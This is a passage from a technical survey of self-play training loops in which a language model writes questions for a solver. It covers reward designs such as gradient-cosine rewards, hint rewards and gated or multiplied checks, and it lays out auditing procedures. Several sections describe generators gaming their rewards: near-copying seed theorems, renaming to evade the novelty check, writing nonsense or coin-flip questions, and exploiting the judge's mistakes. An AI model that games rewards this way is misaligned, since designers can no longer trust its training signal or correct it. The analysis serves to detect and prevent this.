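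The coding version uses the *Absolute Zero* loop. The solver attempts each question eight times, and only questions with some successes and some failures qualify. For each of these, the program computes the gradient g of the solver's loss on a verified solution. It also computes the average gradient, g_ref, over a reference of 32 MATH problems with known solutions. A small training step of size η on the question would lower the reference loss by approximately

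η × (g · g_ref)

where g · g_ref, the inner product, multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. The program computes both gradients at the solver's current weights, so the direction that earns reward changes as the solver learns. It never takes the training step.

A question can raise the inner product just by having a large gradient, so CompassPlay divides by the lengths of both gradients. The result is their cosine, a number from −1 to 1. Suppose the solver had only two weights and g_ref were (1, 1). Question A has the gradient (1, 0.8) and question B has (5, −1). The inner product is higher for B (4 versus 1.8), even though training on B would move the second weight the wrong way. The cosine is higher for A (0.99 versus 0.55).

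In one run of each, the cosine finished 2.3 points ahead of the inner product on coding and 3.0 ahead on mathematics, though the inner product led on mathematics for much of the run. The cosine ignores magnitude, so a question that would barely change the solver can score as high as one that would change it a lot.

Questions about coin flips also get no reward on average under this scheme. If the solver gives each of two one-word answers half the time, the gradients for those answers point in exactly opposite directions, and their cosines cancel over many flips.

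CompassPlay and the difficulty reward were each used to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in three runs of 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks. The first two rows average results over the last quarter of training. The other two compare the methods after the same amount of compute, which is close to the total for a full difficulty-reward run.

| Measure | Difficulty reward | CompassPlay |
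|---|---|---|
| Coding, steps 150 to 200 | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| Mathematics, steps 150 to 200 | 47.7% | 50.4% |
| Coding, after 69 GPU-hours | 56.9% | 57.9% |
| Mathematics, after 69 GPU-hours | 48.1% | 48.8% |

The coding gap in the first row is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The mathematics gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error. CompassPlay took 95 GPU-hours for its 200 steps, while the difficulty reward took 71, and at equal compute CompassPlay's lead shrinks to one point or less. At 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward was ahead on both measures. A longer run with the difficulty reward would show whether it catches up by 95 GPU-hours.

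CompassPlay also had information that its rival lacked, because its reward points towards 32 reference mathematics problems from the same collection as one of the benchmarks. *CompassPlay* treats the mathematics benchmarks as out of domain because the generated tasks are all programming tasks. The gain on that one benchmark was no larger than on several of the others, and coding improved as well, which suggests that the solver did more than imitate the reference problems. A run with an unrelated reference would test this. If it did equally well, the benefit would have little to do with the direction of the reference.

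The same paper includes a rerun of SOAR on the coding model. It took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps and lowered the model's coding score from 46.6% before training to 42.2%. This is weak evidence against SOAR, because it was a single run with several changes to the method, and the original runs lasted up to 200 steps. But it does show that the signal is coarse, since each step scored 256 questions and produced only two to four different rewards.

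### When the generator can see the reference

For theorem proving in Lean, CompassPlay used no outside reference. The generator saw a seed theorem, which the solver had already proved, and wrote a new one. The reward was the cosine similarity between the gradient for the new theorem's proofs and the gradient for the seed's proof. Repeating the seed was the surest way to match its gradient, and the generator soon did so. By iteration 75, 96% of the qualifying theorems were near-copies of their seeds. An audit at iteration 39 found that 77.5% differed from their seeds only in names and spacing, compared with 0.3% under a difficulty reward.

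The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. Near-copies then stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 onwards. Like BLEU, J compares only surface text, so new names can lower it. At iteration 40, 1.5% of the theorems counted as near-copies by their raw tokens, but 4.5% did after the audit standardised the names. This evasion was small but might grow in a longer run.

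With the novelty factor, the solver had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems after 150 iterations, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. *CompassPlay* presents this as a 40% saving in computing, because its method passed 2,010 after 93 iterations. The saving is large even though the lead is only 21 theorems, because progress is slow by that stage. Each figure comes from a single run.

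The version that mostly copied its seeds still beat the difficulty reward by an average of three theorems. The solver attempts every unproved target directly in each iteration, and the generated theorems may have contributed little under any reward in these runs. The choice of reference could be one reason, because alignment with a theorem the solver has already proved doesn't measure progress towards one it hasn't. Bailey and colleagues instead wrote their stepping stones for unproved targets.

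Sundaram and colleagues also found that, in early experiments, their generator often copied example questions from its prompt, so they removed the examples. Hiding the reference makes direct leaks difficult, but the generator can still gradually fit its questions to it. Over 200 steps, each of the 359 reward problems from MATH comes up about 36 times. Results on the held-out problems show that the gains weren't confined to the reward problems.

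The benefit was less clear on a different collection, OlympiadBench. A solver trained only on its hard problems solved 6.9% of the held-out ones. Questions from generators rewarded for progress on HARP raised this to 11.1%. Questions from generators rewarded for progress on MATH raised it to 9.0%, no better than the 9.1% achieved with the difficulty reward. A progress reward can therefore favour questions that suit the problems used to measure progress without being more useful elsewhere.

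*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) found a related problem in training language models as tutors. A reward for learning gains could favour either teaching or giving the answer away, depending on how the test measured learning. The tutors trained with one frozen model as the student, which risks fitting them to that model's weaknesses. A question generator runs the same risk if all its rewards come from one solver or one small reference.

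### Rewarding the effect of a hint

Open-ended requests, such as advice or an essay, have no verified solution from which to compute a gradient. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use a cheaper signal that needs neither a reference nor a judge. The generator writes a request q and a hint h. (The paper calls this model the Proposer and uses "Generator" for the solver.) The solver first answers without the hint. The program then computes how much less likely the same answer becomes when the hint is present:

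δ = (1/T) × Σ [log P(aₜ | q, earlier tokens) − log P(aₜ | q, h, earlier tokens)]

The tokens of the unassisted answer are a₁ to a_T. If δ is 0.05, the hint makes each token about 5% less likely on average. Each score requires generating one answer and computing its token probabilities with and without the hint, but no trial training.

The reasoning behind δ is that a hint will have little effect if the solver already knows what it contains or if the hint is uninformative. A large δ should therefore mean that the request is hard and the hint supplies something missing. But δ measures only how much the hint changes the solver's behaviour. Without the division by T, its average over the solver's possible answers would be the KL divergence between the solver's behaviour without the hint and with it, which is positive whether the hint makes the answer better or worse.

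Long hints can shift the response just by adding text to the prompt, so G-Zero deducts 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond the first 200. A 500-character hint loses 0.09, more than the average δ of about 0.05 among the pairs the solver trains on. G-Zero also subtracts R-Zero's BLEU-based repetition penalty. Neither deduction would penalize a short, original but useless hint such as "Answer in French", which has 16 characters and makes any English answer much less likely.

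A question about a coin flip can also earn reward again. If the hint reveals that the coin landed heads and raises the solver's probability of saying heads from 50% to 99%, a one-word answer earns about 1.6 on average. This case is extreme, but dividing by T does seem to favour short answers. Huang, Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.41 between δ and the length of the unassisted answer. They take this as a sign that the division removed the advantage of long answers, but the division may have overcorrected.

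The solver trains on pairs of answers and learns to prefer the one written with the hint. Only pairs in the lower half of the δ range enter training, partly because hints with a very high δ may contain the answer. This protects the solver to some degree, but it also excludes the pairs with the highest δ, which the generator's reward favours. The choice of filter made little difference. After one round, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 34.96 with the lower half, 34.04 with the upper half and 34.65 with no δ filter, compared with 33.95 before training.

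After two rounds, G-Zero averaged 35.43 and R-Zero averaged 32.59. Four of the seven scores in that average come from one test of instruction-following. If chat, instruction-following and mathematics count equally, G-Zero's lead falls from 2.8 points to 1.4. R-Zero remained better at mathematics (14.1 compared with 11.8), but its scores fell in the other two areas, a decline that G-Zero largely avoided. The hint signal may therefore be useful where no reference exists, if someone reads the highest-scoring hints and checks that they help.

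## Combining the terms and auditing a training run

Rewarding measured progress needs few extra terms, but it takes a lot of compute. Most training loops instead combine a difficulty reward with separate scores for validity, repetition or usefulness. How a designer combines them determines whether a question can fail one check and still receive a high reward.

### Subtraction, gates and multiplication

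R-Zero subtracts the repetition penalty from the difficulty reward and replaces any negative result with zero. The penalty is the cluster's share of the batch, so it cancels the highest difficulty reward only if one cluster fills the whole batch. If half the batch repeats one question and the solver's answers to it split five to five, each copy still gets 0.5, while a unique question on which eight of ten answers agree gets only 0.39. The floor at zero adds a second weakness, because further repetition doesn't lower the reward once the penalty exceeds the difficulty reward.

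R-Quest uses gates, so a question that fails the validity or repetition test gets none of its difficulty reward, however difficult it is. But a gate also makes the reward jump at the threshold. With nine validity responses, a single response can decide whether a question gets −0.06 or its full difficulty reward.

Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) multiplies a difficulty score by the Guide's quality score. The product is zero if either score is zero, but a high difficulty score can still make up for a low, nonzero quality score.

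Multiplication has two other problems. If every question in a batch is too easy, all the products are zero, so clear questions get the same reward as muddled ones. Also, two negative factors give a positive product, so neither factor should ever be negative. For example, Wei and colleagues give a reward of −0.8 for a planted bug that the solver never fixes. Multiplying that by a quality score of −0.5 would give +0.4, which rewards a bug that failed on both measures.

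### Six questions scored by hand

A designer can catch many of these problems before any training by writing one question of each kind and working out its reward. The table below does this for six questions. It uses the tent reward as the difficulty term throughout, so that the columns differ only in their checks and in how they combine them. The other assumptions are:

- The batch contains 128 questions. The reworded repeat is one of 44 versions of the same exercise, which BLEU splits into clusters of two. The other five questions are unique.
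- R-Quest's repetition judge makes no mistakes and compares each question with eight others, so one of the 44 versions passes about 4% of the time. The table gives its average reward.
- The Guide compares each question with an unsolved competition problem. It gives the repeat and the honest problem 4 for relevance and 3 for form, and the coin flip 1 and 3. The trivial question gets 0 and 3, and the nonsense gets 1 and 0. The convoluted problem has a complexity of 3, so its score is zero. Dividing by 8, the highest possible score, puts the result between 0 and 1.

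| Question and split of ten answers | Tent reward | INVALID responses | Guide score | Subtraction (R-Zero) | Gates (R-Quest) | Multiplication (SGS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, all agree | 0 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonsense, all differ | 0.2 | 8 of 9 | 1 of 8 | 0.19 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| Coin flip, 5–5 | 1 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Reworded repeat, 5–5 | 1 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 8 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
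| Convoluted but valid, 5–5 | 1 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest frontier problem, 6–4 | 0.8 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 8 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

In every column, at least one bad question gets a higher reward than the honest problem. Under R-Zero's rule, three bad questions do, and an honest problem with a five–five split would only tie with the coin-flip question.

The last two columns simplify the real methods. R-Quest's difficulty reward is half the tent reward, so its positive entries would be half as large and its penalty would be twice as large relative to them. SGS works with Lean proofs, where a coin flip could not receive a reward. Its column shows the result of applying the same multiplication to free-text questions with majority votes.

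Most of these failures come from missing checks. R-Zero has no validity judge, R-Quest doesn't test usefulness, and SGS doesn't test for repetition. If a designer applies R-Quest's two gates first and multiplies whatever remains by the Guide's score, the honest problem gets a reward of 0.70, the coin flip 0.50, the repeat 0.03, the convoluted and trivial questions 0, and the nonsense −0.39. The honest problem ranks first, as it should, but the coin flip is still uncomfortably close. None of the three groups tested this combination.

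Adding checks also reduces the reward for sound questions. If three judges each give a sound question 0.8 out of 1, multiplying the scores leaves about half of its difficulty reward. Subtracting the three shortfalls is harsher, since it reduces a difficulty reward of 0.8 to 0.2. If three gates each independently reject 10% of sound questions, 73% pass all three. An extra judge is therefore worth adding only if it catches something that the others miss.

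### How GRPO magnifies a small leak

The 0.19 for nonsense in the subtraction column looks harmless next to 0.79 for an honest problem. But GRPO compares each question only with the others in its group, and R-Zero's groups contain four questions. Suppose three are trivial and the fourth is nonsense, with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.2 before the repetition penalty. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the nonsense gets an advantage of

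(0.2 − 0.05) / 0.087 ≈ 1.7

and each trivial question gets about −0.6. An honest problem with a reward of 0.8 would get exactly the same 1.7 in its place. A generator that writes mostly trivial questions therefore gets as strong a push towards nonsense as towards good problems, and nonsense is much easier to write. Larger groups make this worse. If only one of n outputs has a nonzero reward, its advantage is √(n − 1), which is 3.9 for a group of sixteen.

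The leak can also lead to a larger one. Once nonsense is common, a group may contain three nonsense questions and one coin flip, and the coin flip then gets the 1.7. A genuine problem in its place would get the 1.7 too, so what the generator learns depends partly on which of the two it writes more often.

WIST (by a different Li and colleagues than R-Quest) uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the same groups, the nonsense would get an advantage of 0.15 and the honest problem 0.6, keeping the fourfold difference in reward. This helps less when every group in a batch has small advantages, because Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales small gradients. WIST also skips the update for a document if the solver always or never answers its questions correctly.

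SGS doesn't use groups, since its generator writes only one theorem per unproved target. Bailey and colleagues instead rescale the rewards across the whole batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the best theorem in a batch scored 0.7, a nonsensical theorem with a reward of 0.025 would be rescaled to about 0.04. It would reach 1 only if no other theorem in a batch of up to 3,323 scored higher.

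A designer who wants to keep GRPO can fix this particular problem by giving no difficulty reward when the most common answer appears fewer than three times in ten. R-Zero already applies that limit when it selects questions for the solver, but not when it rewards the generator. Nonsense would then earn the same reward as trivial questions. A small negative reward would be better, because GRPO does not push the generator away from nonsense when both earn the same reward.

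### What each error should cost

In Ask-E, Pratt and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a success, 0.2 for a question that is too easy, and −0.2 for one that is too hard. They subtract 0.05 for each badly formatted turn.

These rewards discourage questions that are unlikely to succeed. Let c be the chance that a question succeeds and h the chance that it is too hard. Its expected reward is c + 0.2(1 − c − h) − 0.2h, while a question that is certainly too easy earns 0.2. The riskier question is better only when c > h/2. If it cannot be too easy, it must succeed more than a third of the time. If both errors earned 0, any chance of success would be enough.

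Training changes the relative effect of these rewards again. Pratt and colleagues use an algorithm called CISPO with groups of sixteen, and the version of CISPO that Bailey and colleagues describe divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. Suppose a group has four successes, eight questions that are too easy and four that are too hard. Their advantages are then +1.61, −0.23 and −1.15 respectively, so the push away from a question that is too hard is five times as strong as the push away from one that is too easy. If both errors earned 0, each would get an advantage of −0.58. If a group contains only questions that are too easy or too hard, the advantages depend on which of the two rewards is higher, but not on the sizes of the rewards.

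The low price for hard questions discourages unclear ones that defeat both solvers, but not coin flips.

WIST gives an invalid question −0.1 and RISE gives one −1, but "invalid" here mostly means that a program can detect the fault. WIST applies a set of rules to catch malformed or unverifiable question–answer pairs, and RISE penalizes bad formatting. If RISE's judge decides that a well-formatted question has no answer, the question only misses a bonus of 0.2. A formatting mistake therefore lowers RISE's reward much more than an impossible question does.

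The right penalty for an ill-posed question depends on how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge gives one verdict per question, accepting ill-posed questions with probability a and valid ones with probability b. An accepted question earns D, and a rejected one loses L. An ill-posed question earns less than a trivial one, on average, when

L > aD / (1 − a)

and a valid question is still worth writing when

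L < bD / (1 − b)

In round ten, R-Quest's judge accepted about 14% of the ill-posed held-out questions and 60% of the valid ones. A wide range of penalties, from about 0.16D to 1.5D, would satisfy both conditions.

That room can disappear during training, because those rates come from questions that the generator did not write for this judge. If the generator finds a style of ill-posed question that the judge accepts more than 60% of the time, the first condition requires a penalty above 1.5D, and valid questions are then no longer worth writing. At that point no change to the penalty can help, and the designer needs a better judge.

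### One model or two

Huang and colleagues tested whether the generator and solver should be separate models. The table shows the average mathematics score and the share of pseudo-labels that matched Gemini's answers.

| Round | Separate: score | Separate: labels right | Shared: score | Shared: labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
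| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

The gap in the first round is small enough to be due to chance. By the third round it is more than three and a half points, and the shared model's score has fallen in every round since the first, so separate models seem better in this loop.

The reason is less clear. Huang and colleagues suspect a shared bias, but the shared model also receives every update meant for the generator, and learning to write questions might make it worse at answering them. A third version, with a single model trained on both tasks and a separate solver supplying the pseudo-labels, could distinguish between these explanations.

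Sharing one model between the two roles may matter less when the answers come from an outside source. WIST uses one model for both roles and takes its answer keys from web pages. On Qwen3-4B-Base it averaged 43.1 over eleven benchmarks, compared with 40.6 for R-Zero in the same evaluation. But web pages also give the generator new subject matter, which could explain some of the difference, and the WIST experiments did not include a version with separate models.

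It probably matters more whether the generator shares its weights with the judge. RISE uses the current solver as the judge, rather than the generator, to reduce reward hacking. In Ask-E, however, the generator's current weights produce the answer key during training. Ask-E never trains on the text of those answers, but each update to how the generator writes questions also changes the model that produces the key. If memory allows only two models, one should be used only as the generator.

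### What to measure in each round

A rising reward can mean better questions or better exploitation of the reward, so the designer needs measurements that the generator is not trained on. After each round, before the solver trains on the new questions, an audit can work like this:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from everything the generator wrote, and another 200 from those that passed the filters. Have a judge from outside the loop decide which are valid.
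2. Group the second sample by type of exercise and record the share of the five largest types.
3. Have a strong model solve the valid questions, then compare its answers with the pseudo-labels.
4. Record the average length of the questions, and the share that use any common construction, such as a conclusion with several "or" clauses.

After the solver has trained, test it on human-written problems that play no part in the loop.

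The question-labelling prompt in R-Quest (Li et al.) is a good model for the first step. It gives the judge only the question, without the pseudo-label, and requires it to attempt a solution before giving a verdict. The judge chooses among six categories, which separate open-ended questions from those with missing conditions, contradictions or garbled text. One category is for questions the judge can't assess, and an audit should report these separately instead of counting them as invalid. A rise in that category may only mean that the questions have become too hard for the judge.

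In the second step, Li and colleagues show the questions to a model one at a time. Each question either joins an existing group or starts a new one, and the first question in a group remains its example. This prevents the group's definition from widening as more questions join.

Comparing the two samples from the first step shows how the filter changes the share of valid questions. R-Zero's filter lowered that share, so a designer who checked only the raw output would have overestimated the quality of the solver's training data.

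The third step needs a separate count of missing answers, because a solver that often runs out of space before answering needs a different fix from one that confidently gives wrong answers.

When the loop has specific targets, the designer can also check whether the solver practices on questions written for a target before solving it. Bailey and colleagues looked at the last 300 theorems that SGS proved. As the first proof of a target approached, the solver trained more and more often on theorems written for that target. This could mean that these theorems helped, but a solver that was improving for other reasons would also become able to prove both them and the target. Withholding the practice theorems for a random half of the targets would show whether they help.

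The audit takes little computing compared with training. In R-Quest, one update of the generator uses 2,048 candidate questions and up to 19 solver responses for each, so the five updates in a round can take about 195,000 responses. The audit needs about 400 validity verdicts, up to 400 reference answers and, if it repeats the grouping in three orders, 600 grouping decisions. That is less than 1% of the number of responses in a training round, though each comes from a more expensive model.

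### How much a sample of 200 can show

If 76.5% of a random sample of 200 questions are valid, as in R-Zero's first round, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.765 × 0.235 / 200) ≈ 0.059

or 6 percentage points. The Wilson interval, which Li and colleagues use and which behaves better near 0% and 100%, runs from 70% to 82%.

A comparison between two rounds includes the error from both, so a change has to exceed about 8 points before it is clearly more than chance. Such a comparison would detect R-Zero's fall from 76.5% to 39.5%, but it could miss a decline of three points per round over two rounds. Reducing the margin of error for a single round to 3 points would take about 770 questions. Pooling several rounds, or fitting a trend through them, usually takes less work and can find a slow decline.

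The margin accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a person rechecks some of the verdicts and finds that 10% of the accepted questions are ill-posed and 5% of the rejected ones are valid. The estimated share of valid questions then falls from 76.5% to 0.765 × 0.90 + 0.235 × 0.05, or 70%. That correction is about as large as the margin itself, so an hour spent rechecking verdicts may improve the estimate more than collecting a few hundred more automatic verdicts.

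### Which pattern points to which problem

No single measurement identifies the problem, but combinations of them often do.

| What the audit finds | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions are valid, especially after filtering | Ill-posed questions earn the difficulty reward | Answers from outside the solver, or a validity gate |
| The reward's judge accepts as many questions as before, but the auditing judge accepts fewer | The generator exploits the reward judge's mistakes | Stop the run and retrain or replace that judge |
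| The largest types grow, but the repetition penalty doesn't | The generator rewords old questions | Compare tasks or solutions instead of wording |
| Questions get longer or share one construction, and held-out scores stall | Valid but useless questions | A usefulness score, or anchors from real problems |
| Most questions are valid, but fewer pseudo-labels are right | The questions are too hard for a majority vote | Easier questions, or answers from outside the solver |
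| The questions look sound, but held-out scores fall | The solver's own training, or a fault that the auditing judge misses | Read the questions, and check whether the solver's answers have become nearly identical |

The fifth pattern can occur without gaming, because a generator that writes valid, difficult questions will also produce it. In that case, a heavier validity penalty would wrongly penalize those questions.

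The second pattern shows up only if the audit uses a different judge from the reward. Training favours questions that the reward's judge wrongly accepts, so these become more common in the generator's output than in an ordinary set of questions, and the same judge would accept them again in the audit. Using the same model with a different prompt is a weak safeguard. A model from another developer is better, although two models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

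Even a separate judge loses some of its independence if the designer keeps adjusting the reward to improve the judge's ratings. Having someone read about 50 random questions each round without a checklist helps catch new kinds of bad questions, which a checklist won't include.

### When to stop

If the auditing judge's acceptance rate drops sharply while the reward judge's stays high, that is reason enough to stop the run immediately, because further training would only strengthen the exploit.

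The other question measurements work as early warnings but are a poor basis for deciding when to end a run. Stopping R-Zero when its label accuracy first fell would have left its score about a point below its best, which came in the third round. The score then dropped by 2.6 points in the fourth.

Scores on held-out problems are a better guide to timing, even though they show the decline one round late. If the designer saves the models after every round, the delay wastes one round of computing, and the designer can restore the best version of the solver. Testing the solver on the same 1,500 problems each round would usually detect a drop of 2.6 points. If 11% of the results change between rounds, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.7 points. A smaller drop calls for one more round before deciding, unless the question audit's results have also worsened.

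The problems used to choose the stopping point should not also be used for the final score. If five rounds were equally good and each average had a random error of half a point, the highest-scoring one would look about 0.6 points better than it was. Li and colleagues report the best of five rounds for every method they compare, and they choose it using the benchmarks themselves, so all of those scores are probably a little too high. Using a second set of human-written problems only once, after the run has ended, avoids this.
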